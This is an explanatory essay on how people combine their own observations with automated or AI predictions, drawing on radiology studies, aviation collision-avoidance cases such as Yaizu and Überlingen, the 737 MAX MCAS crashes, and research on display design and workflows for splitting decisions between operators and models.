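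People sometimes reject fewer alarms as they gain experience. The radiologists looking for blood clots rejected 30% of the AI's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right or stopped checking them so carefully, and the rejection rates alone don't show which.

People don't always trust a model too much when it raises no alarm. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI helped radiologists most when it was confident that a condition was absent, but even then it did better alone than they did with its help. On average, they trusted these negative results too little, although trusting them would have led some radiologists to make mistakes in the rare cases where the AI missed something.

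### Aversion, appreciation and indifference

Psychologists used to treat the weight people give to algorithms mostly as a matter of attitude. Lee and colleagues summarise two well-known findings. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid it even when it still outperforms the human alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, which is called algorithm appreciation. The findings are compatible because people may welcome an algorithm until they see it fail. But neither attitude explains how a radiologist can discount an AI's prediction and also count some of the evidence behind it twice.

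In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and colleagues tested whether the score that college admissions officers happened to see changed their decisions. The officers saw a score from one of two models that often disagreed, but the screen didn't show the disagreement. The experiment was therefore narrower than its title suggests, because it didn't test whether officers respond to uncertainty they know about.

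Where the two scores differed, showing the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be random. Lee and colleagues say their data rule out an effect larger than roughly one point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so even a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to be admitted, whichever model had produced the score. This does not by itself show that the scores influenced the officers. The officers read the same grades and essays that the models had used, so their decisions would tend to match the scores even if they never looked at them. They may also have used the scores but discounted small differences. To find out whether officers respond to uncertainty, a university could show some of them both scores and others only one, then compare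 how closely their decisions follow the scores when the models disagree.

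## When should operators follow the machine against their own senses?

A radiologist can decide how much weight to give an AI, but pilots must sometimes follow the machine. Because of a known fault in human perception, pilots in cloud must fly by their instruments even if they feel sure the aircraft is doing something else. They must also obey a collision alert to climb, even if a controller has just told them to descend, because the crews of both aircraft have to act together.

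### Why pilots in cloud can't trust their balance

People sense their position with their eyes, their inner ears, and nerves in the skin, muscles and joints. Up to 90% of this orientation depends on sight, according to *Airman Education Programs*, a training page from the US Federal Aviation Administration. In cloud, pilots can't see the horizon and are left with their other senses, which can't reliably detect a steady turn.

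The inner ear detects turning with three small canals filled with fluid. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hairs, and the brain interprets this as rotation. If the turn continues at a constant rate, the fluid catches up, the hairs straighten and the feeling of turning fades.

A pilot may not feel a turn that builds up slowly. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) puts the threshold for feeling a turn at an acceleration of about one degree per second per second. If an aircraft's rate of turn grows half that fast, after six seconds it is turning at three degrees per second, fast enough to complete a circle in two minutes, and the pilot may not have noticed.

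Ending the turn causes the opposite error, because the fluid in the inner ear takes 15 to 20 seconds to come to rest. A pilot who has just levelled the wings can feel that the aircraft is turning the other way, and may bank back into the original turn to correct this. Flight Safety Australia's *Don't believe your ears* describes a milder form called the leans, which often starts when a pilot looks down at a map and the aircraft slips into a gentle bank. The pilot can lean to compensate, as long as they don't roll the aircraft. Acceleration after take-off on a dark night can also feel like the nose rising, which gives the pilot a strong urge to push it down.

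Once a turn has become steady, it feels much the same to the pilot as flying straight. The feeling of flying straight therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is almost no evidence that the plane is flying straight. Just after the turn ends, the feeling is misleading. Experience doesn't correct this, because a veteran's inner ear works like a beginner's.

Instructors train pilots to ignore their own sense of the aircraft's tilt and follow the artificial horizon, an instrument that uses gyroscopes to show how the aircraft is tilted. Gyroscopes can fail, so pilots also learn to compare instruments. If the artificial horizon shows a bank to the left and the compass heading is swinging left, two separate instruments indicate a left turn.

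### How two aircraft avoid each other

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for another aircraft and prepare. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, usually an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot should respond within about five seconds.

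When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. At 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft moves 25 feet per second. Once both are moving, they gain 50 feet of separation every second, or 1,000 feet in 20 seconds. If one crew stays level, the aircraft gain only 500 feet in that time. If that crew does the opposite of its instruction at the same rate, both aircraft climb or descend together and gain no separation.

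A pilot who goes against the alert therefore also cancels the effort of the crew that obeyed.

### The near-collision over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided over the sea near Yaizu. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard was climbing out of Tokyo while a DC-10 with 250 aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller noticed the conflict about a minute before their paths would cross. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number.

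The 747's captain had just begun to descend when TCAS instructed him to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain kept descending.

The pilot could see the DC-10 and thought he could avoid it by eye. He also assumed the controller knew the full traffic situation, and he feared a climb at that height would stall the aircraft. Simulator tests later showed that he could have climbed safely. He would have been at about 37,800 feet when the paths crossed, some 2,000 feet above the DC-10's actual height.

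Eyesight was a poor guide because an aircraft at high altitude has nothing behind it to help a pilot judge its height or movement. The two aircraft were closing at about 400 metres per second. From five nautical miles away, the DC-10 looked about as big as a 3-centimetre object seen from six metres. It took 16 seconds to look three times as large and another three seconds to double again, which left about four seconds before the two aircraft passed. An aircraft on a collision course usually stays in the same place on the windscreen and grows, but the DC-10 moved across the 747's windscreen while the 747 was still turning. When the 747's captain pushed the nose down harder to pass underneath, the DC-10 was already slightly lower than the 747.

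The investigators' best estimate is that the aircraft passed 135 metres apart, with a height difference of about 40 metres. The 747's dive threw passengers, cabin crew and trolleys against the ceiling, and 100 people were injured, nine of them seriously.

The DC-10's pilots also acted on what they saw, with a better result. About five seconds before the paths crossed, they could see the top of the 747's fuselage and realised that it was diving. They pulled up despite a continuing alert to descend, and the investigators judged this appropriate. By then the 747 was close enough for them to see which way it was pointing, which nobody could have seen when the alerts sounded, 36 seconds before the aircraft passed. The pilots had to pull up only because the other crew had gone against its alert. The European ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) identifies following the alert as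 the most important lesson.

### The collision at Überlingen

Seventeen months later, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. This time the machine contradicted a controller rather than the pilots' eyes. The Tupolev's crew had seen the 757, but the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, concluded that neither crew could judge the risk of a collision by sight when the alerts came.

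| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, then says that the other aircraft is on the right, when it is on the left |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the 757 to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
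| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned this and later repeated the instruction to "climb", but nobody pursued the point.

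The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that didn't show conflict warnings on the screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe had spotted the danger but couldn't reach him because the telephone lines were down.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. Both crews would also have been safe if they had both followed TCAS. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the 757 crew followed TCAS, and both descended.

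The captain's choice was understandable given the rules he had. His aircraft's manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, along with looking out of the window. The international procedures told pilots to use their best judgement. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that this ambiguity had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but said he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

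TCAS also had a weakness. It could reverse its instructions during an encounter only if the aircraft were far enough apart in height. These two descended almost together, so it never reversed them.

### What the rule says

The Japanese investigators published their report eleven days after Überlingen. They asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to give TCAS priority over controllers. Fullbrook (2002) noted strong parallels between the two cases. The BFU made a similar request that October, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

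Under ICAO's procedures, a pilot must follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS, because descending to avoid another aircraft could fly the plane into the ground.

The exception covers dangers that the manoeuvre itself would create. It doesn't allow a pilot to disobey because he can see the other aircraft and thinks the alert is wrong. The procedures warn that the aircraft he sees may not be the one that caused the alert, and that his view of the encounter may mislead him, especially at night. He might be watching the lights of an airliner that will pass safely overhead while a second, unseen one climbs towards him from below.

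The DC-10's last-second pull-up is a hard case for this rule. Read strictly, the ban on opposite manoeuvres would have forbidden it, though the pilots could have argued that continuing to descend would endanger the aircraft. Explicitly allowing such manoeuvres would probably do more harm than good, because the 747's captain also believed he could see what to do.

### Advice from a probabilistic model

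TCAS mostly projects the aircraft's current paths forward and applies fixed rules to the result. Its successor, ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, starts from a model that assigns probabilities to the ways each aircraft might move. For example, an intruder that is level now might stay level, climb or descend. The model also allows for pilots who respond late.

The designers assign a cost to each outcome. A collision has an enormous cost and an alert a small one, with extra costs for advice that changes direction. A computer then works backwards from the moment when the paths would cross, and finds the advice with the lowest expected total cost in every situation:

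J(s) = the minimum over *a* of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ].

Here *s* is the situation, including the height difference, both vertical speeds, the time left and any advice already given. The advice is *a*, which can be "no alert", *c* is its immediate penalty, and *P* is the probability that the situation will be *s′* a moment later. The computer does this calculation before the system enters service and stores the answers in a table. In flight, the unit estimates the current situation from its imperfect sensors and looks up the best advice.

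The calculation compares alerting early with waiting for more information. Suppose one collision counts as much as 10,000 alerts, and a certain situation occurs a million times. Alerting at once produces a million alerts and 100 collisions, which together count as 2 million alerts. Waiting five seconds lets most of the aircraft move apart by themselves, which cuts the alerts to 100,000, but the delay raises collisions to 150. The total is then 1.6 million, so waiting is better. If the delay led to 250 collisions, the total would be 2.6 million, and the system should alert at once.

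Giving collisions more weight would make the system alert earlier. Setting a threshold for acting on a smell of gas involves the same trade-off, except that the system can also wait and look again.

In the developers' simulations, ACAS X led to fewer collisions and fewer needless alerts than TCAS because it separates dangerous encounters from harmless ones more accurately. Having fewer needless alerts may also give crews less reason to doubt the next one. These results depend on how realistically the simulations represent pilots, and at both Yaizu and Überlingen, one crew did the opposite of its TCAS instruction.

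### When the software was wrong

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when an unreliable machine has priority over its operators. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. Each had a sensor for this angle on both sides, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

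MCAS moved part of the tail by itself instead of giving advice that a pilot could decline, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Both crashes happened in daylight. The pilots could tell that the nose was going down, and the sensor on the other side contradicted the faulty one. But several false warnings at once made the cause hard to identify.

Pilots could sometimes overcome the fault. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel meant to replace it. After they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

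Using a single sensor was dangerous because sensor faults can be rare and still cause most activations. Suppose a sensor reads far too high on one flight in 100,000, and an aircraft flies at a dangerously steep angle on one flight in a million. In 10 million flights, MCAS would activate 100 times because of a bad sensor and 10 times because of a real danger, so ten out of eleven activations would be false. If MCAS required both sensors to agree, and they failed independently, a false activation would happen about once in 10 billion flights. Sensors can also fail together, for example because of ice, so the real improvement would be smaller.

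The FAA let the aircraft fly again only after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings, activates only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

### When a rule of machine priority makes sense

These cases suggest five conditions that favour such a rule. The table applies them to the aviation cases and to the operator who smells gas.

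| | Instruments in cloud | TCAS alert | MCAS before the crashes | Smell of gas, model says 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human perception is known to mislead | Yes | Yes, until very close | No, in daylight | Sometimes |
| Only seconds to act | Often | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Sensors are cross-checked | Yes | Partly | No | Depends on the plant |
| Someone else relies on the response | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
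| A false alarm costs little | No | Usually | No | The model gives no alarm |

Each condition matters for a different reason. During a known illusion, a person's confidence is poor evidence that she is right. When there are only seconds to act, nobody can investigate, so someone has to decide in advance whether the machine or the person takes priority. When crews have to coordinate, one crew's decision to go against the machine is dangerous even if it is correct, because the other crew can't know about it.

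Operators can rely less on cross-checking when a machine's false alarms do little harm. Following a broken artificial horizon can be fatal, so pilots compare it with other instruments. TCAS depends on the altitudes that aircraft report, which can be wrong, so it is designed for a margin of 300 to 700 feet. A needless alert typically moves an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude. MCAS had no cross-check, and a false activation could destroy the aircraft.

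Having only seconds to act does not by itself justify following the machine. The 737 MAX crews had very little time, and giving the software priority put them in danger. People who have minutes or hours can check before deciding, so they need different procedures.

The priority rule for TCAS also applies only when the system issues a resolution advisory. If another aircraft's transponder doesn't report its altitude, TCAS can't issue one, however close the aircraft comes. A crew that sees it on a collision course should still get out of the way. The operator who smells gas is in a similar position. A 2% estimate is more like having no advisory than having one, so the rule that pilots must obey an advisory gives her no reason to ignore the smell.

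## What should the operator be shown when the two disagree?

Unlike an airliner's crew, an operator who smells gas usually has a few minutes to think, so what her screen shows can affect what she does. If it shows only a risk estimate of "2%", she can't tell whether the estimate already accounts for the smell, whether it is reliable tonight, or how much the smell should change it.

### Is the observation already in the estimate?

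People who have a prediction of their own and one from an algorithm tend to settle somewhere in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting:

final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction.

The mistake is that people keep *w* about the same in every case, whether or not they know something that the algorithm doesn't.

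Suppose a formula predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager knows that a promotion the formula doesn't include will add 60 sales of the first product, and she predicts 170. She has no extra information about the second but predicts 120. If she averages her predictions with the formula's, she gets 135 and 110 instead of the correct 160 and 100. She has relied on the formula too much for the first product and too little for the second. If she had adjusted the formula's predictions only for the promotion, she would have added 60 to the first and nothing to the second, and both would have been right.

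Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. People tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which factors the algorithm considered cut the error by 25%, even when they weren't told how it combined them. In a third, steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked cut the error by 34%.

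A plant could do the same with two lines on the screen. The first would list what the model used (pressure, flow, temperature and the maintenance record), and the second what it lacked (smells, sounds and anything seen on a round). If the developers later make the smell an input, they have to move it to the first line, or operators will count it twice.

It is less certain that such a list makes people more accurate. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, had 664 people in the United States predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and the prediction of a model that had been given only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. The researchers did not tell one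 group about this, told another once at the start, and told the third at the start and again beside every house, with the three facts highlighted. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, then predicted 12 more without feedback.

All three groups had a smaller average error than the model, by $17,466 with no prompt, $15,560 with one prompt at the start and $20,226 with constant reminders. The differences between the groups' overall errors could be due to chance, but the single prompt made predictions slightly worse among people with less experience of browsing for homes.

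Learning that a model lacks some information can make people distrust it without helping them correct its predictions. One experienced participant, who had seen only the initial prompt, wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", especially since they were missing information. Another, who saw the reminders, started from the model's prediction, assumed it was for a house with average bathrooms and materials, and adjusted from there. This is the right way to use a model with known gaps. Reminders seem to have encouraged this approach among experienced participants, whose predictions became much easier to explain as a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing facts.

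The prompts may have added little in this experiment because participants had only eight facts to consider and could discover what the model got wrong on their own over 12 practice houses. Of all participants, 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. A reminder could help screeners at a child-welfare hotline more, since they have hundreds of facts to consider and may wait months to learn how a case turned out.

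The heating example shows why a list of missing inputs can also mislead. Heating predicts house prices fairly well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because other facts, such as the year of construction, can carry much of the same information. Participants mostly learned to ignore it, but an operator might not have the chance to learn this. If she hears a compressor rattling and the screen shows that the model has no microphone, she may raise the estimate, even though the rattle also disturbs the flow and the model's estimate already reflects that. Holstein and colleagues point out that designers often can't check for this overlap, because nobody has recorded the missing fact.

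### Which readings deserve attention?

A plant may record hundreds of readings, far more than an operator can take in. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick out a few facts about each case instead of giving a verdict. An operator who sees the actual readings can check them and combine them with what she knows.

How the operator should interpret the highlighted facts depends on why the algorithm chose them. Let *I* be the set of highlighted facts and *X_I* their values. A naive operator's belief about everything else is P(· | *X_I*), while a sophisticated operator's is P(· | *X_I*, the algorithm chose *I*). Suppose the algorithm highlights the pressure whenever it is abnormal, and tonight it highlights the temperature instead. A sophisticated operator concludes that the pressure is normal, while a naive one doesn't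 rule out that it is abnormal.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing the display for naive readers, who don't infer anything from which readings are highlighted. Sophisticated readers do, so they can learn more from the same screen, but a display designed for them can become a code. For example, the algorithm could highlight the temperature whenever a leak is likely and the pressure whenever it isn't. Operators who know the code can tell from the choice alone whether a leak is likely, but a new colleague sees a normal temperature and relaxes. Guo and Spiess prove that a policy that is best for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Finding such a policy can also take an impractical amount of computing.

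In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home reduced the loss from wrong beliefs by more than half, compared with always showing the same facts. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, since some facts mislead more than they help. A drop in pressure, for instance, looks alarming to an operator who doesn't know that a valve opened on schedule, so the screen should show both facts or neither.

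The simulation had no human participants, and its simulated readers knew exactly how the facts usually go together. Still, it supports a simple change to the leak display, which is to highlight unusual readings instead of always showing pressure, flow and temperature. The fixed display presents a frozen flow meter's number as if it were normal. Highlighting could show that the flow hasn't changed since two in the morning, which would help the operator judge the reliability of the 2% estimate more than knowing the model's average accuracy would.

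### Should she see the estimate before she has looked?

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of them in *To trust or to think*, an experiment with 199 people. One required people to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the last showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

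Operators who dislike a screen will learn to click through it. Designs that require an extra step also take time, which operators can spare on a quiet round but not when gas is filling a room. A plant could require the extra step only when the estimate and the observation lead to different actions.

Showing advice less often may also make people take it more seriously. In an experiment on risk predictions, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found that people responded more to an algorithm's advice the less often they received it. The correlation between frequency and influence was modest (−0.29), and the rarer advice may have had more influence because it was better chosen. People without advice predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, which the algorithm never did, and constant advice could erode that habit.

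Recording the observation before showing the score also has a statistical benefit, apart from any effect on effort. Like the tornado spotters who had radar on their phones, operators who already know the score is high may imagine more smells. If they reported a smell in 40% of the hours without a leak instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio of a report would fall from 8 to 2. A report would then raise a 60% risk estimate to 75% instead of 92%.

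She can avoid this by writing "faint smell, north side" before the estimate appears. She doesn't need to record a verdict, and doing so might even do harm, because some people will then defend it.

### Does it help to know that the first opinion came from an AI?

The Strasbourg study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), tested this directly. It used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 cases and could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add their own. The boxes looked the same whoever had drawn them. For a random half of the cases, the second reader learned whether the first reader was the AI or a person.

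The AI alone gave the right answer for 74.0% of breasts, with a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The five radiologists had about the same sensitivity on average but a specificity of 84.5%, so they raised far fewer false alarms. When the AI read first, a second reading raised the share of right decisions to 80.8%, still below the 85.0% reached when a radiologist read first.

The second readers corrected an error in 84 of 440 readings (19.1%) when they knew that the first reader was an AI, and in 60 of 440 (13.6%) when they didn't. These are shares of all readings, including those where the AI had made no error. Across the whole study, their corrections removed 193 false alarms and caught 20 cancers that the first reader had missed.

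With disclosure, the second readers made 24 more corrections and wrongly dismissed one more cancer, seven compared with six. With so few dismissals, the study can't rule out that extra scepticism leads readers to dismiss more cancers. The increase in corrections is also uncertain, because it comes from four readers who saw the same women, and the simple test used to compare the conditions doesn't account for this. A second analysis that allowed for repeated readings of the same woman also found more correct decisions with disclosure, but it included cases in which the first reader was a person.

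The label probably helped because the second readers knew what it meant. Before they started, they had received a page on the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. They dismissed 63% of false alarms for large harmless calcifications, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of those for benign lumps. This makes it less striking that, for equally right or wrong first readings, Sossavi and colleagues found the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Readers may have been more critical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot, since some of its boxes contained only normal tissue.

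Labeling the 2% estimate "leak model" would do little to help an operator who doesn't know how the model fails. A short note would help more, such as "small leaks often score below 3%" or "scheduled venting raises the score". From the first note, she would learn that a low score is weak evidence against a small leak, which may be what she is smelling.

### Asking for the observation instead of a verdict

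All these designs require the operator to combine the smell with the estimate in her head. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI did this badly. A plant can instead have her report what she noticed and let software combine it with the estimate.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compare two ways a company could ask a person for judgment to feed into an algorithm. The company would usually ask for her forecast. It could instead ask how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that she has and the algorithm doesn't use. They call her answer to this second question the private information adjustment.

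Asking the manager only for an adjustment is better than asking her for a full forecast because people are inconsistent. A full forecast includes her errors in handling data the algorithm already has, which make it harder to recover the part only she can contribute. Suppose sales are the sum of a part the algorithm knows exactly and a part *U*, with a variance of 100, that only the manager can estimate. Her errors have a variance of 300 for the data the algorithm has and 100 for *U*. If she gives a full forecast, the software can subtract the known part, but the remainder is *U* plus both kinds of error. The best it can do is give the remainder a weight of 100/(100 + 300 + 100), or 0.2, using the same kind of weighting as data assimilation. This reduces the expected squared error from 100 to 80. If she reports only the adjustment, the weight is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, and the error falls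 to 50.

If she made no errors with the public data, both questions would leave an error of 50. If her estimates of *U* were very poor, with an error variance of 1,000, the errors would be 93 and 91, and it would hardly matter which question the company asked. Both cases are consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' proof that the advantage grows with people's random error in using public data and shrinks with their random error in using private data. Experiments with students and online workers supported the predictions.

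An operator can't easily say by how many percentage points a smell should raise a risk, so the plant's form should ask for even less. It could look like this:

| Step | On the screen |
|---|---|
| She fills in | Smell at the compressor: none, faint or strong |
| She fills in | Other possible sources: venting, wind from the plant next door |
| She fills in | Anything else: vapour, noise, or "something is wrong but I can't say what" |
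| Then she sees | Model's estimate: 2% (20 leaks in 1,000 past hours with this score) |
| Then she sees | Used: pressure, flow, temperature, maintenance record. All readings current |
| Then she sees | Past hours with this score and this smell: how many there were, and how many had a leak |

The three grades of smell are useful because a yes-or-no answer throws information away. Suppose the 114 hours with a 2% score and a reported smell break down as follows:

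| Smell | Hours with a leak | Hours without a leak | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Faint | 6 | 88 | 6.4% |
| None | 4 | 882 | 0.45% |

If the operator reports only whether there is a smell, a "yes" puts the risk at 14% however strong the smell is, so the operator should call the emergency crew but leave the unit running. If the operator also grades the smell, a strong one puts the risk above the 20% threshold for a shutdown, while a faint one only just justifies calling the crew. The screen should show the counts as well as the percentages, because ten leaks in 20 hours give only a rough estimate of the risk.

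Each additional question leaves fewer past hours that match all the answers. There might be only three with a 2% score, a strong smell and no venting. The plant then needs a model that learns from all the hours together how much weight to give each answer. Business forecasters face a similar choice. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) tested a method that repeatedly adjusts the weights on human judgment and model predictions as it learns. It was more accurate than letting people adjust the model's forecast, correcting their judgment statistically, combining separate forecasts, or using the judgment as an ordinary input. So the benefit of a person's judgment depends partly on how the software uses it.

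Once operators have logged enough compressor rattles, the plant can also compare hours with the same score and check whether leaks are more common in those with a rattle. Alur and colleagues' method applies the same principle, using human judgment to separate cases an algorithm can't distinguish. If the rattle makes no difference, the plant can stop asking about it.

The main objection to a form is that experts often can't put into words what they have noticed. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which asking people to write down their criteria pushed them towards ones that were easier to explain but less reliable. An operator given boxes for smell and noise might stop paying attention to everything else, so the form needs the option "something is wrong but I can't say what". The Flemish doctors' unexplained gut feelings about sick children seemed to be informative, but to find out whether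 its operators' unease is too, a plant has to record it and check what happened next.

An operator who sees an immediate danger, such as gas jetting from a cracked flange, should raise the alarm before filling in the form.

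## Which procedures settle the disagreement well?

Even with a good form, the operator's observation and the model's estimate will sometimes support different actions, and the plant needs a rule for those cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hours have a leak. The model raises the alarm in 80 of the hours with a leak and in 990 of the 9,900 without one. Operators on their rounds smell gas at the same rates as the model raises the alarm, both with and without a leak, and their errors are unrelated to the model's.

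| Rule | Leaks missed | False alarms | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides | 20 | 990 | 10,000 rounds |
| The model decides | 20 | 990 | None |
| Either can raise the alarm | 4 | 1,881 | 10,000 rounds |
| A colleague settles disagreements | 10 | 277 | 10,000 rounds and 1,814 rulings |
| The model decides when it is confident, the operator otherwise | 16 | 300 | 2,950 rounds |
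| If either raises the alarm, someone checks with a gas meter | 9 | 38 | 10,000 rounds and 1,977 checks |

These figures assume that the colleague is as accurate as the operator and that their errors are unrelated. The confident model classifies 7,000 hours as leak-free, five of which have a leak, and raises the alarm in 50 hours, 40 of which have a leak. The meter detects 95% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 2% of hours without a leak.

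Letting either the operator or the model raise the alarm results in the fewest missed leaks but nearly doubles the false alarms, so it suits a response that takes little effort, such as a walk to the compressor. The low number of missed leaks also depends heavily on the operator's and the model's errors being unrelated. If 12 of the 20 leaks that the model misses are too small for the operator to smell, the plant misses 12 leaks instead of four. Giving the model the final say makes most sense when there are only seconds to act, as with a collision alert. The meter does well because it is more accurate than either the operator or the model, and the plant needs it in only a fifth of the hours.

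### The same rules in breast screening

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million screening examinations. When an AI replaced one of the two readers, the number of cancers found hardly changed and initial readings fell by half. But disagreements often increased. Arbitration rose by 270% in one study and 305% in another, although it fell by 21% in the Stockholm trial.

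Sorting mammograms by the AI's score and giving low-risk ones fewer human readings, or none, worked better. Detection again hardly changed, recalls fell by 11%, and in most of these studies the sorting saved between 44% and 70% of the initial readings. Detection held steady partly because the researchers set their thresholds to preserve it. Most of the 13 studies were also simulations on past mammograms.

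When either a radiologist or an AI can trigger a recall, the results depend on whether a panel reviews the flagged cases first. In a German simulation without a panel, one radiologist plus an AI found as many cancers as two radiologists, but the recall rate could have reached 25.5% instead of 13.4%. Lehnen and colleagues kept the panel and found that adding an AI to two human readers increased the number of cases the panel reviewed by 61%, recalls by 22% and cancers found by 9.5%. They estimate that replacing one reader with the AI would still have found about half of the extra cancers, with only 2% more recalls.

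Such comparisons don't separate the effect of the rule from the effects of the AI, the threshold and the country. De Vries and colleagues avoided this problem in Aberdeen by using the same AI to test 17 workflows on the same 10,889 women. The table compares four of these workflows with ordinary double reading.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, then a second look if only the AI is suspicious | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
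| No second reader if the first reader and the AI both see nothing suspicious | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both of these changes together | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| No second reader whenever the first reader and the AI agree | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

The combination does well because it moves human effort from cases where everyone agrees to cases where the AI and the readers disagree. It saves 31% of readings if one person takes the second look and 19% if three do. The researchers simulated everything except the second look, so readers might behave differently if they knew nobody would check a mammogram after them.

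### Predicting which division of work is best

There are too many ways to divide work between people and an AI to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes measuring one curve and calculating the rest. Two of the three researchers also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.

The curve is V(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of "true" at *x*. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. So the AI should decide the case itself if

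V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*),

and a person should decide it otherwise. If people see the exact value of *x* in the cases they decide, the accuracy of the whole system is the average of max(V(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*) over all cases.

To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 American adults judge 30 statements each in July 2024. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and 65.4% were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize. For each value of *x*, the researchers fitted a short straight line to the results for statements with similar values.

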